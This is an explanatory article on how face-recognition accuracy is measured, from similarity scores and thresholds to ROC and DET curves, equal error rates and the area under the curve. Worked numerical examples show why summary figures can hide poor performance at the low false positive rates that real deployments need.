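# Measuring face-recognition accuracy with ROC curves, and why low false positive rates decide how a system can be used

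## What does a face-recognition system output when it compares two images?

Face recognition is the automated comparison of faces in photographs or video to establish whether they show the same person. It is used to unlock phones and check travellers at passport gates, and police use it to search collections of mugshots for a face from a security camera. Early systems relied on features that engineers designed by hand. Since about 2015 the leading systems have been deep neural networks, according to *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (de Freitas Pereira, Schmidli and colleagues, 2022). Accuracy has improved a great deal. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, by Grother, Ngan and Watson of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms from developers around the world, reports results for one company, Rank One Computing. The company's 2017 algorithm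 failed to match 28% of pairs showing the same person when it was set to wrongly match only one in a million pairs showing different people. By 2023 the failure rate was under 0.2%.

A face-recognition system can make two types of error, so measuring its accuracy takes two numbers. These are usually shown together on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots correct matches against false ones. Each point on the curve comes from counting the scores that the system gives to pairs of images.

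Systems use those scores for two tasks. In verification, or one-to-one comparison, someone claims an identity and the system checks the claim, as phones and passport gates do. Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011), in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*, phrase the question as "is this person who he claims to be?" In identification, or one-to-many search, nobody has to claim an identity. The system compares one image, the probe, with a gallery of enrolled people and returns the most likely candidates. If the person in the probe is not in the gallery, the system should return nobody. Some searches report only candidates whose score passes a set level, while investigators often take the top few whatever their scores and review them by eye. Both kinds of search consist of many single comparisons, each with its own chance of error.

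### From two images to a score

A passport gate, for example, compares the photograph stored in a traveller's passport with one its camera has just taken. The software first finds the face in each image and locates landmarks such as the eyes. It then rotates, scales and crops the image so that the landmarks fall in standard places. For three of the networks that de Freitas Pereira and colleagues tested, the crop measures 112 by 112 pixels, and in a frontal face both eyes lie on pixel row 52 and are 36 columns apart.

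A neural network then turns each crop into an embedding, also called a template or feature vector. This is a list of numbers, commonly 512 of them, that gives the face's coordinates in an abstract space. Developers train the network to sort a very large set of labelled photographs by person. ArcFace, a widely used training method, adds a margin to this task, so the network has to place images of one person close together in angle and leave a gap between them and images of everyone else. The people at the gate were mostly not in the training set, so developers rely on this arrangement carrying over to new faces, which it does well but not perfectly.

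The last step compares the two embeddings. A common measure is the cosine similarity, which Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, write for images a and b as

s(a, b) = f(a) · f(b)

where f(a) and f(b) are the embeddings, each scaled to length 1, and the dot means multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. The result lies between −1 and 1. With only two coordinates instead of 512, the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) point in nearly the same direction and give 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, whereas (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) are at right angles and give 0. This number is the similarity score.

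A score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores that the same algorithm gives to other pairs, because developers choose their own scales, some running from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading a score of 0.96 as a 96% chance that the two images show one person. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives an example using two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from Idemia scored the pair at 6803.72 and one from Paravision scored it at 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because on either scale fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the pair 0.562, a higher number than Paravision's, but the match failed because about one in 500 pairs of different people score that high on NEC's scale.

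### From a score to a decision

To get a yes or no, the system compares the score with a threshold and declares a match if the score is at or above it. The threshold is a policy choice that, according to NIST, belongs to the system's owner, though owners may well keep the developer's setting.

Testing the decision requires pairs of images already known to show the same person or two different people. Biometricians call a same-person pair "mated" or "genuine" and a different-person pair "non-mated" or "impostor". Two kinds of pair and two possible decisions give four outcomes.

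| | System declares a match | System declares no match |
|---|---|---|
| Same-person pair | True positive | Miss (false negative) |
| Different-person pair | False positive | True negative |

Three rates follow, and the denominators matter:

- False positive rate (FPR) = false positives ÷ all different-person pairs
- True positive rate (TPR) = true positives ÷ all same-person pairs
- Miss rate = misses ÷ all same-person pairs = 1 − TPR

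Suppose a system correctly matches 1,950 of 2,000 same-person pairs and wrongly matches 10 of 100,000 different-person pairs. The TPR is 97.5%, the miss rate is 2.5%, and the FPR is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. The share of declared matches that are wrong is a different figure, 10 out of 1,960, or about 0.5%. It would rise if the test included more different-person pairs, even with the same algorithm and threshold.

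The measured FPR also depends on which different-person pairs the test uses. A young man and an elderly woman are easy to tell apart, so a test full of such pairs will produce a misleadingly low FPR. NIST therefore recommends pairing people of similar age, sex and ethnicity.

Biometric standards call the FPR the false match rate (FMR) and the miss rate the false non-match rate (FNMR). Many research papers write false accept rate (FAR), false reject rate (FRR) and true accept rate (TAR) for FPR, miss rate and TPR, so "TAR at FAR 0.1%" means the TPR at the threshold where the FPR is 0.1%. Strictly speaking, FAR and FRR describe whole transactions, which can include repeated attempts and photographs that the software cannot process. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (Schulz, Funk and colleagues, 2025) accounts for unusable photographs with the formula FRR = FTA + (1 − FTA)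 × FNMR, where FTA is the share of images that yield no template. If 2% of images are unusable and the miss rate is 1%, the gate rejects 2.98% of rightful travellers, nearly three times the miss rate.

### Why no threshold removes both errors

If every same-person pair scored higher than every different-person pair, an operator could set the threshold between the two groups and make no errors. Most pairs do separate this way. Dai and colleagues measured cosine scores for a large network on people they had screened to exclude anyone in its training data. The median different-person score was 0.001, an angle of almost 90°, and 99% of these scores were below 0.11. But about one in a million reached 0.53, well inside the range of same-person scores. At a threshold of 0.205, the FPR was 1 in 10,000 and the network missed 1.65% of same-person pairs. Lowering the FPR to 1 in a million required a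 threshold of 0.527, which raised the miss rate to about 19% (95% interval 16% to 24%).

Raising the threshold can only turn matches into non-matches. Where the scores for same-person pairs and different-person pairs overlap, a higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more misses.

Same-person scores fall when a face, or the picture of it, changes. *DiverAge* (2026) averaged the similarity between images of the same people at different ages and found, across several recognition systems, that it generally declines as the age gap grows. The effect is small in adults over short periods. Schulz and colleagues photographed volunteers, mostly young adults, in a controlled studio for more than two and a half years, and their scores varied more from one day to another than over the whole period. The effect is larger in young children. In *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition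 for Infants and Toddlers* (2026), the best TPR between a first session and any later one was 47.55%, at an FPR of 0.1%.

Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, runs one ArcFace model on three standard sets of pairs, which allows a direct comparison of causes of error. At an FPR of 1%, the model missed 0.23% of pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of ordinary news and web photographs, 2.4% of pairs with an age gap of 30 years, and 1.2% of pairs that set a frontal view against a profile. At an FPR of 0.01%, it missed 0.3%, 5.3% and 5.5%, respectively. I would not rely on the exact values at 0.01%, because LFW has only 3,000 different-person pairs and fewer than one false positive is expected among them at that rate, but the ordering is plausible.

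Face recognition works within a range of pose, lighting, sharpness and resolution that Grother calls the "capture envelope". Outside it, same-person scores drop and different-person scores can rise. A face only 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against a stranger's, and a head turned away from the camera raises both the miss rate and the FPR.

Different people who look alike can also receive similarity scores high enough to confuse them. When Grother, Ngan and Watson searched a gallery of 12 million mugshots with a photograph of Ngan's sister, ten algorithms ranked Ngan first, though with weak scores. Identical twins are the extreme case. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 NIST test whose threshold gave an FPR of 1 in 10,000 on people who were not twins. At that threshold, most algorithms accepted one twin as the other 98% to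 99% of the time, and even the best did so 47.5% of the time. No practical threshold helps much, because the twins' scores lie among the same-person scores.

### What "99% accurate" leaves out

Accuracy, in the everyday sense, is the share of all pairs that the system gets right. If p is the share of same-person pairs in the test, then

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

so the figure depends on the threshold, through the two rates, and on the mix of pairs, through p.

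A test laid out like LFW has 3,000 same-person pairs and 3,000 different-person pairs, so a system that is 99% accurate makes 60 errors. At a high threshold, these might be 58 misses and 2 false positives, an FPR of 1 in 1,500. At a low threshold, they might be 2 misses and 58 false positives, an FPR of about 1 in 52. Most people would want the high threshold on their phone, though accuracy is 99% at both. If the test instead had 10 same-person pairs and 990 different-person pairs, a program that answered "different people" every time, without looking at the images, would also score 99% despite never recognising anyone.

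Grother, Ngan and Watson therefore respond to the claim "our algorithm is 99.5% accurate" by asking at what FPR the figure was measured, if it is a TPR, and how big the database was, if it comes from a search. Published results show why the FPR matters. Dai and colleagues reproduced an accuracy of 99.82% on LFW for a public ArcFace model. For a smaller network on IJB-C, a harder benchmark, they cite a TPR of 97.53% at an FPR of 1 in 1,000 and 94.68% at 1 in 100,000. The drop from the LFW figure has more than one cause, because the models and images differ. The two IJB-C figures come from the same network on the same benchmark, so they differ only because the threshold changed.

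## How is an ROC curve built from same-person and different-person scores?

The two IJB-C results, at FPRs of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, are two points on one ROC curve. The full curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis at every possible threshold. Anyone who has each pair's score and knows whether the pair shows the same person can draw the curve without knowing how the algorithm works.

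### Forming and scoring the pairs

Each photograph in a test set is labeled with a name or number that identifies the person. Two photographs with the same label form a same-person pair, and two with different labels form a different-person pair. A set of n photographs contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, nearly all of them different-person pairs if the set covers many people. Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026), in *Beyond ROC-AUC*, started from 9,164 LFW photographs of 1,680 people, which form about 42 million pairs. They kept 59,489 same-person pairs, with no more than 2,000 from any one person, and drew 2 million different-person pairs at random. They then scored the same pairs with both of the networks they were comparing. Someone with 100 photographs supplies 4,950 same-person pairs, compared with one pair for someone with two photographs, so without the cap a few celebrities could largely determine the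 TPR.

Phillips and colleagues describe two standard ways to choose the different-person pairs. In the round-robin protocol, the software compares every probe with every gallery image, and the same probes supply both kinds of score. In the true-impostor protocol, the different-person scores come only from people who have no image in the gallery, which is closer to a stranger trying to get through a gate. A 2002 NIST test used galleries of 3,000 people, with 6,000 probe images of those people and 6,000 of outsiders. Each gallery therefore gave 6,000 same-person scores and 18 million different-person scores.

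Wrong identity labels distort the curve. If two people share one label, correctly telling them apart counts as a miss. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, report substantially lower miss rates after NIST moved to a mugshot collection with more reliable labels. If one person has two labels, their images can form a "different-person" pair with a very high score. That pair counts as a false positive even at strict thresholds, where false positives are otherwise rare.

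All the scores then go into one pool because the system will apply the same threshold to everybody. NIST points out that a system usually cannot adjust its threshold to the person in the photograph. Averaging separate curves for each person at equal FPRs would describe a system that sets a separate threshold for each person.

### Fifteen scores worked through

Suppose a small test has five same-person pairs, with scores of 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.62 and 0.45, and ten different-person pairs, with scores of 0.66, 0.48, 0.40, 0.31, 0.29, 0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.03. The procedure is:

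1. Merge the scores into one list, highest first, and keep each pair's label beside its score.
2. Start with the threshold above the highest score. Nothing matches, so the curve begins at (0, 0).
3. Lower the threshold past one score at a time. If the pair it reaches is a same-person pair, the TPR rises by 1/5 and the curve moves up by 0.2. If it is a different-person pair, the FPR rises by 1/10 and the curve moves right by 0.1.
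4. Stop when every pair matches, at (1, 1).

| Threshold lowered to | Pair that now matches | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.91 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.91 | same person | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.84 | same person | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.77 | same person | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.66 | different people | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.62 | same person | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.48 | different people | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.45 | same person | 0.2 | 1.0 |
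| 0.40 | different people | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.31, 0.29, 0.22, 0.18, 0.12, 0.07, 0.03 in turn | different people | 0.4, rising by 0.1 each time to 1.0 | 1.0 |

The resulting curve is a staircase, because a threshold that falls between two scores gives the same point as the next score above it. A threshold of 0.70 therefore gives the point (0, 0.6), with no false positives and three of the five same-person pairs matched. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 gives (0.1, 0.8). Lowering it to 0.43 gives (0.2, 1.0), where the system matches every same-person pair but also two of the ten different-person pairs.

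The staircase depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10,000, or squaring them all, would leave it unchanged, so algorithms with very different scales, like the ones that compared John Lennon's photographs, can appear on the same plot. The ratio of same-person to different-person pairs has no systematic effect either, because each axis shows a fraction of only one kind of pair. With a thousand different-person pairs of the same kind instead of ten, the steps to the right would be smaller, but the curve would follow roughly the same path.

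With ten different-person pairs, the measured FPR is either 0 or at least 0.1, so the horizontal line from (0, 0.6) to (0.1, 0.6) connects two measured points with no data between them. The true FPR can be above 0 even when the measured FPR is 0. If the true FPR at a threshold of 0.70 were 5%, ten independent pairs would still produce no false positives about 60% of the time. Many face-recognition systems have to run at FPRs of 1 in 10,000 or lower, which fall in the gap between those two points.

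### Ties and the spaces between points

If the fourth same-person pair had scored 0.66 instead of 0.62, it would tie with the highest-scoring pair of strangers, and no threshold could accept one and reject the other. Lowering the threshold to 0.66 would accept both, and the curve would run diagonally from (0, 0.6) to (0.1, 0.8). A program that processed the tied pairs one at a time would instead draw a corner at (0, 0.8) or (0.1, 0.6), depending on which pair came first in the file. The corner at (0, 0.8) would overstate the system's accuracy, because no threshold can produce that result.

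Tied scores are rare when scores have many decimal places and common when a system rounds them. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, the curve has at most 101 steps however many pairs the test contains, and the operator may find no threshold that gives an FPR close to the desired one.

Plotting software usually joins neighbouring points with straight lines. A system could reach a point on one of these lines by choosing randomly between the two thresholds. If it tossed a coin for each pair to choose between thresholds of 0.70 and 0.60, it would on average have an FPR of 0.05 and a TPR of 0.7, halfway between the results for the two thresholds. Choosing at random is undesirable in uses such as passport gates. A more cautious convention is to report the highest TPR at any single threshold whose measured FPR is no higher than the target. For a target of 0.05 in this example, that TPR is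 0.6.

Large tests do not plot every step. For visa photographs, NIST had about ten billion different-person comparisons. Grother and colleagues choose a series of FPRs and find the threshold for each one from the different-person scores alone:

T = Q(1 − FPR)

where Q is the quantile function, so that Q(0.99) is the score that 99% of different-person pairs fall below. With ten billion scores, the threshold for an FPR of 1 in a million is roughly the 10,000th highest. They then count how many same-person scores reach it, which gives the TPR.

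### The curve as two tail areas

As the number of pairs grows, the steps shrink and the staircase approaches a smooth curve. Let d(x) be the probability density of different-person scores, meaning the height at score x of a histogram with very narrow bars and a total area of 1. Let s(x) be the density of same-person scores. For a threshold t,

FPR(t) = ∫ d(x) dx, from t to ∞

TPR(t) = ∫ s(x) dx, from t to ∞

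Each rate is the area under one distribution to the right of the threshold.

The slope of the curve has a useful meaning. Lowering the threshold by a tiny amount h adds about d(t) × h to the FPR and s(t) × h to the TPR. The ratio of the two additions is the slope:

slope at t = s(t) / d(t)

The slope of the ROC curve at threshold t is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the score t is among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs. Where the slope is 20, raising the FPR by 0.01 percentage points raises the TPR by about 0.2 percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each type of error is and how often the system compares images of different people.

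If a higher score is always stronger evidence that two images show the same person, the ROC curve's slope falls steadily from left to right and the curve bulges towards the top left corner. A dent in a smooth curve means that some range of scores is weaker evidence than a range below it. This could happen, for example, if tiny blurred faces tended to score highly against one another. In a staircase built from fifteen scores, dents such as the corner at (0.1, 0.6) come only from having so few pairs.

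### Normally distributed scores

If both sets of scores follow normal distributions (bell curves), a formula gives the whole ROC curve. Only the order of the scores affects the curve, so we can shift and rescale them to give different-person scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Same-person scores then have mean μ and standard deviation σ, both measured in standard deviations of the different-person scores.

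Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A chosen FPR fixes the threshold z, because the area above z must equal that FPR:

FPR = 1 − Φ(z), so z = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

The TPR is the share of same-person scores at or above z. The threshold lies (z − μ)/σ standard deviations above their mean, so

TPR = 1 − Φ((z − μ)/σ) = Φ((μ − z)/σ)

where the last step uses the symmetry of the bell curve. With μ = 5 and σ = 1, the formula gives:

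| FPR | Threshold z | TPR | Slope at z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.28 | 99.99% | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 99.6% | 0.42 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 97.2% | 19 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 90.0% | 440 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 76.9% | 6,800 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 59.7% | 78,000 |

Each tenfold cut in the FPR needs a smaller rise in the threshold than the one before, but loses more same-person matches. Cutting the FPR from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 lowers the TPR by 2.4 percentage points. Cutting it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million lowers the TPR by 17 points, because the threshold is then in a range where many same-person scores lie.

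The spread of the same-person scores also affects the TPR. If σ is 2 instead of 1, perhaps because the photographs vary more in pose and lighting, the TPR at an FPR of 1 in 100 drops from 99.6% to 90.9%. At an FPR of 1 in a million, it drops only from 59.7% to 54.9%, because the threshold is close to the mean of the same-person scores.

Real face scores can depart from the bell curve where the FPR is lowest. A normal distribution fitted to the median and the 99% point of Dai and colleagues' different-person scores gives thresholds of about 0.175 for an FPR of 1 in 10,000 and about 0.22 for 1 in a million. The measured thresholds were 0.205 and 0.527. The fit is tolerable at 1 in 10,000 but useless at 1 in a million, where an operator who set the threshold at 0.22 would let through many times more strangers than planned. The formula helps explain how μ and σ shape the curve, but it cannot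 replace a count of actual high-scoring pairs.

### Reading off a result

The TPR at a fixed FPR is the height of the curve at that FPR on the horizontal axis. Test reports often print the miss rate instead, which is 1 minus the TPR. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the company Iris ID had a miss rate of 0.0108, or a TPR of 98.92%, at an FPR of 0.000001 (1 in a million) in a comparison of border-crossing photographs. (The "ROC" in the headline is a company, formerly Rank One Computing.) Fixing the FPR makes it possible to rank algorithms by miss rate, and Iris ID's placed 112th among more than 350.

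An operator can also start from a required TPR and use the curve to find the lowest FPR that allows it. In the table for normal scores, a TPR of at least 90% means accepting an FPR of about 1 in 10,000.

Many papers report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the FPR and the miss rate are the same. On an ROC plot with ordinary axes, it lies where the curve crosses the straight line from the top left corner to the bottom right one, since on that line TPR = 1 − FPR. In the fifteen-score example, the crossing is at (0.2, 0.8): a threshold of 0.48 accepts two of ten different-person pairs and misses one of five same-person pairs, so the EER is 20%. A staircase can also jump over the line without landing on it, and software then interpolates. For normal scores, setting the two rates equal gives z = μ/(1 + σ), so

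EER = Φ(−μ/(1 + σ))

With μ = 5 and σ = 1, this is 0.62%.

The EER is convenient because it doesn't require choosing an FPR, but few operators would run a system at the EER threshold. At that threshold, a system with an EER of 0.62% accepts about one stranger in 160, far too many for a phone lock. Comparing systems by EER can also lead to choosing the wrong one. Ahmed and Imtiaz found an EER of 3.9% for FaceNet, an influential network from 2015, and 4.4% for ArcFace, which makes FaceNet look better. But at an FPR of 1 in 1,000, FaceNet missed 8.6% of same-person pairs and ArcFace missed 7.8%, so the two ROC curves cross somewhere between those points. These error rates are all far higher than other tests have found for ArcFace models on LFW, perhaps because of how the software located and cropped the faces. The example is therefore better evidence of the EER's limits than of how accurate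 the two networks are.

One-to-many searches have their own version of the curve. As Phillips and colleagues define it, the horizontal axis shows the share of searches for people outside the gallery in which at least one candidate reaches the threshold, so only the highest score in each search matters. The vertical axis shows the share of searches for enrolled people in which the right person reaches the threshold and ranks first. Unlike the curve for pairs, this one need not end at (1, 1), because even with no threshold a search fails if somebody else scores higher. The height of the curve at its right-hand end is therefore the share of searches for enrolled people that rank the right person first.

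### Logarithmic axes and the DET curve

On ordinary axes, the part of the curve that matters for face recognition is almost invisible. Ahmed and Imtiaz note that FPRs from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 take up 99.9% of the width. On a plot 10 centimetres wide, all lower FPRs fit in the leftmost tenth of a millimetre, and the curve of any good system looks like a vertical line followed by a horizontal one.

A logarithmic FPR axis gives every factor of ten the same width. If the axis runs from 1 in a million to 1, the rates below 1 in 1,000 fill half of it. Phillips and colleagues and NIST both use such an axis because applications run at low false positive rates. The points on the curve keep their values and order, but the curve changes shape, so its slope on the page is no longer the likelihood ratio. Interpolating between points with a straight line also gives different values. If the TPR is 90% at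 an FPR of 0.001 and 96% at 0.01, the interpolated TPR at 0.003 is 91.3% on ordinary axes and 92.9% with a logarithmic FPR axis.

A logarithmic axis cannot show zero. In the fifteen-score example, the points (0, 0.2), (0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6) would disappear, and the curve would begin at an FPR of 0.1, the smallest nonzero rate that ten different-person pairs can measure. Grother and colleagues start their plots at the lowest FPR that the number of comparisons can support.

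The vertical axis has a similar problem, because the curves of good systems all lie close to a TPR of 100%. On visa photographs in NIST's 2020 results, an algorithm from VisionLabs missed 0.07% of same-person pairs at an FPR of 1 in 10,000, and one from ASUSTek missed 0.43%. On an ordinary plot 10 centimetres high, the two curves would be about a third of a millimetre apart there, though ASUSTek's algorithm missed about six times as many pairs. Plotting the miss rate on a logarithmic scale makes this difference easy to see. At an FPR of 1 in a million, the miss rates were 0.36% and 2.09%, again a factor of about six, so the gap between the curves on a logarithmic plot is almost the same at both points.

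A detection error tradeoff (DET) curve plots one error rate against the other. It is a later addition to ROC analysis, which grew out of radar work during and after the Second World War, when engineers had to decide whether a signal on a receiver was an aircraft or noise. Psychologists then used ROC analysis to study how people detect faint sounds and lights, and Green and Swets set out the theory in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). Martin, Doddington and colleagues proposed the DET curve in *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance* (1997) for systems that recognise speakers and languages from recorded speech.

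Their plot has the FPR on the horizontal axis and the miss rate on the vertical one, so better systems lie closer to the bottom left. Both axes use a normal deviate scale, which places each rate p at the position Φ⁻¹(p). A rate of 50% sits at 0, 10% at −1.28 and 1% at −2.33. Normal scores then produce a straight line. If x = Φ⁻¹(FPR) and y = Φ⁻¹(miss rate), the threshold is z = −x, and the formula for the TPR turns into

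y = −(x + μ)/σ

The line falls at 45 degrees when σ = 1 and less steeply when σ is larger. Random guessing gives the line y = −x, and a larger μ moves the line away from y = −x, towards the bottom left corner.

A straight DET curve shows that some rescaling of the scores would make both distributions normal, which is enough for the formula to hold over the range where the line is straight. Martin and colleagues go a little too far in treating a straight line as visual confirmation that the scores themselves are normally distributed. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing every score x by eˣ would leave it just as straight, though the new scores would be strongly skewed.

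Martin and colleagues ended their axes at an error rate of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, but NIST's face-recognition tests go down to 1 in a million. On a normal deviate scale, each tenfold drop at these low rates takes up less space than the one before. The step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 is 0.76 units long, while the step from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million is only 0.49. Many face-recognition reports therefore use logarithmic scales on both axes and still call the result a DET curve. According to Ahmed and Imtiaz, the international standard for biometric testing also specifies the DET curve for showing the two error rates, although many papers still report a single number first, such as the EER or the AUC, the area under the ROC curve.

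Neither an ROC curve nor a DET curve shows the threshold on its axes. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) plots miss rates against false positive rates for one-to-many searches. Higher thresholds lie further to the left on these curves, but a reader cannot tell which threshold produced each point. The ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) lists a separate plot of error rate against threshold. An operator who has picked a point on the curve needs that plot, or the table behind it, to find the threshold to set.

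## What does the area under the curve measure, and what can it hide?

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. A system that gives every same-person pair a higher score than every different-person pair has an AUC of 1, and a system that scores pairs at random has an AUC of about 0.5. The AUC is popular largely because it needs no threshold and makes systems easy to compare. It has a serious weakness for face recognition, because almost all of the area lies at false positive rates far too high for a phone or a passport gate.

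### Two meanings of the same area

Write TPR(u) for the height of the curve at an FPR of u. Then

AUC = ∫ TPR(u) du, from 0 to 1

The horizontal axis has length 1, so the AUC is also the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. In the fifteen-score example, the staircase has a height of 0.6 over the first tenth of the axis, 0.8 over the second tenth and 1.0 over the rest. The area is 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.80 = 0.94.

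The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair, so it can also be calculated by counting, without a curve. Five same-person scores and ten different-person scores can be combined in 50 ways. The same-person scores 0.91, 0.84 and 0.77 are each higher than all ten different-person scores, 0.62 is higher than nine of them, and 0.45 is higher than eight. The same-person score is higher in 47 of the 50 combinations, which gives the same 0.94 as the area under the curve. A tie counts as half, which matches the area under the diagonal that a tie produces on the curve. If the score of 0.62 had been 0.66, it would have tied with one different-person score, and the count would be 47.5 out of 50.

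The two meanings agree in general because of how the curve moves. When the threshold drops by a tiny amount dt at the score t, the curve moves right by d(t) dt, where d(t) is the density of different-person scores. The strip of area above that step has height TPR(t), the chance that a random same-person score is at least t. Adding up the strips gives

AUC = ∫ d(t) × TPR(t) dt, over all t

The area of each strip under the curve is the chance that the different-person pair scores about t, multiplied by the chance that the same-person pair scores at least t. The strips add up to the chance that the same-person pair scores higher than the different-person pair.

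An AUC of 0.94 means that, given one random pair of photos of the same person and one random pair of different people, the system scores the same-person pair higher 94% of the time. This is different from getting 94% of its decisions right, because a system in use, such as a passport gate, sees only one pair at a time and has to compare its score with a threshold.

The shortfall from 1 has a useful interpretation too. For each same-person pair, find the lowest FPR at which the system would accept it. In the example these rates are 0, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and their average is 0.06, which is 1 − 0.94. In general,

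1 − AUC = average of FPR(s) over all same-person scores s

where FPR(s) is the share of different-person pairs that score above s. A same-person pair that scores no better than a typical pair of strangers needs an FPR of 0.5. It lowers the AUC 500 times as much as a pair that needs an FPR of 0.001. To an operator who runs the system at 1 in 10,000, both pairs are simply misses.

### How little the low-FPR end can contribute

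The part of the plot below an FPR of 0.001 is 0.001 wide and at most 1 high, so it can add no more than 0.001 to the AUC. A system that accepts no same-person pairs at FPRs below 0.001 but all of them at higher FPRs therefore has an AUC of 0.999. This could happen if one in a thousand different-person pairs, perhaps twins or mislabelled photographs, outscored every same-person pair. At a gate set to an FPR of 1 in 10,000, the system would turn away every rightful traveller.

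False positive rates from 0 to 1 in a million contribute at most 0.000001 to the area under the curve (AUC), so an AUC printed to three decimal places cannot show whether a system works at those rates.

An AUC does guarantee something at higher FPRs. The curve never falls from left to right, so everywhere to the left of u its height is at most TPR(u). The area missing above that stretch is then at least u × (1 − TPR(u)), and it cannot exceed the total missing area, 1 − AUC. Hence

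miss rate at FPR u ≤ (1 − AUC) / u

With an AUC of 0.999, the miss rate is at most 1% at an FPR of 0.1 and at most 10% at an FPR of 0.01. At an FPR of 0.001 the limit is 100%, so the AUC no longer guarantees anything. To guarantee a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 1 in a million, the AUC would have to be at least 0.9999999. Real curves are usually much better than this worst case, but the AUC doesn't show how much better.

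### Two systems whose curves cross

A low weight on the important region would do little harm if the system with the larger area were always better there too. The normal-score formula shows that it need not be. With μ and σ as before, the difference between a random same-person score and a random different-person score is normal with mean μ and variance 1 + σ², and the AUC is the chance that this difference is above 0:

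AUC = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

Suppose system A's same-person scores have mean μ = 4 and standard deviation σ = 1, and system B's have μ = 6 and σ = 2.5. B's same-person scores are higher on average but vary much more, so some fall among its different-person scores. A's AUC is Φ(2.83) = 0.998 and B's is Φ(2.23) = 0.987, so someone comparing the AUCs would choose A.

| FPR | TPR of system A | TPR of system B |
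|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.7% | 97.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 95.3% | 92.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 81.9% | 87.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61.1% | 81.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 39.6% | 75.6% |
| 1 in a million | 22.6% | 69.1% |

At an FPR of 1 in a million, A accepts 23% of same-person pairs and B accepts 69%. The curves cross where (4 − z)/1 = (6 − z)/2.5, which gives a threshold of z = 2.67 and an FPR of 0.0038, or about 1 in 260. B is better at every FPR below that point. B's advantage there adds only about 0.0002 to its area, while A's modest lead at higher FPRs adds about 0.011 to its own, more than fifty times as much.

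This happens because the two systems' same-person scores have different spreads. A few of B's same-person pairs score so low that the system accepts them only at a high FPR, which lowers its AUC. Most of A's same-person pairs are accepted once the FPR rises slightly, so they lower its AUC very little, but a strict threshold rejects them. The percentages are only an illustration, because real scores do not follow bell curves this far into the tail. But ROC curves can cross whenever two systems' same-person scores have different spreads.

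### A small reversal with real systems

In Ahmed and Imtiaz's LFW comparison, FaceNet had the better AUC and EER, but ArcFace did better at an FPR of 1 in 1,000.

| | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (95% interval) | 0.985 (0.985 to 0.986) | 0.979 (0.978 to 0.980) |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.001 (95% interval) | 0.914 (0.911 to 0.916) | 0.922 (0.919 to 0.924) |

Ahmed and Imtiaz used the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty. They drew a new sample from their pairs 200 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the AUC and TPR each time. They gave both networks the same resampled pairs, so a batch of difficult photographs would affect both. FaceNet had the higher AUC and ArcFace had the higher TPR in essentially all of the samples.

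The reversal is real in these data but small. The TPRs differ by 0.8 percentage points, or about 490 of the 59,489 same-person pairs, and the AUCs differ by 0.0065. The intervals are probably too narrow because the bootstrap resampled pairs rather than people, a limitation Ahmed and Imtiaz acknowledge. They found no reversal between the two voice systems or the two iris systems they tested in the same way. The result shows that an AUC ranking can be wrong at a stricter threshold, but not that this happens often.

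Their results also contain a clue to why ArcFace's AUC is lower. They report the decidability index d′, which is the distance between the two mean scores divided by a pooled standard deviation:

d′ = (mean same-person score − mean different-person score) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. If both sets were normal, the AUC would be Φ(d′/√2). ArcFace's d′ is 3.84, which would give an AUC of 0.997, but its measured AUC is 0.979. The likeliest explanation is a small group of same-person pairs, perhaps badly cropped, that score about as low as pairs of strangers. Such pairs need an FPR of about 0.5 on average, so if ArcFace had them in just 1.3% more cases than FaceNet, its AUC would be 0.0065 lower. At any usable threshold, each would still count as only one miss.

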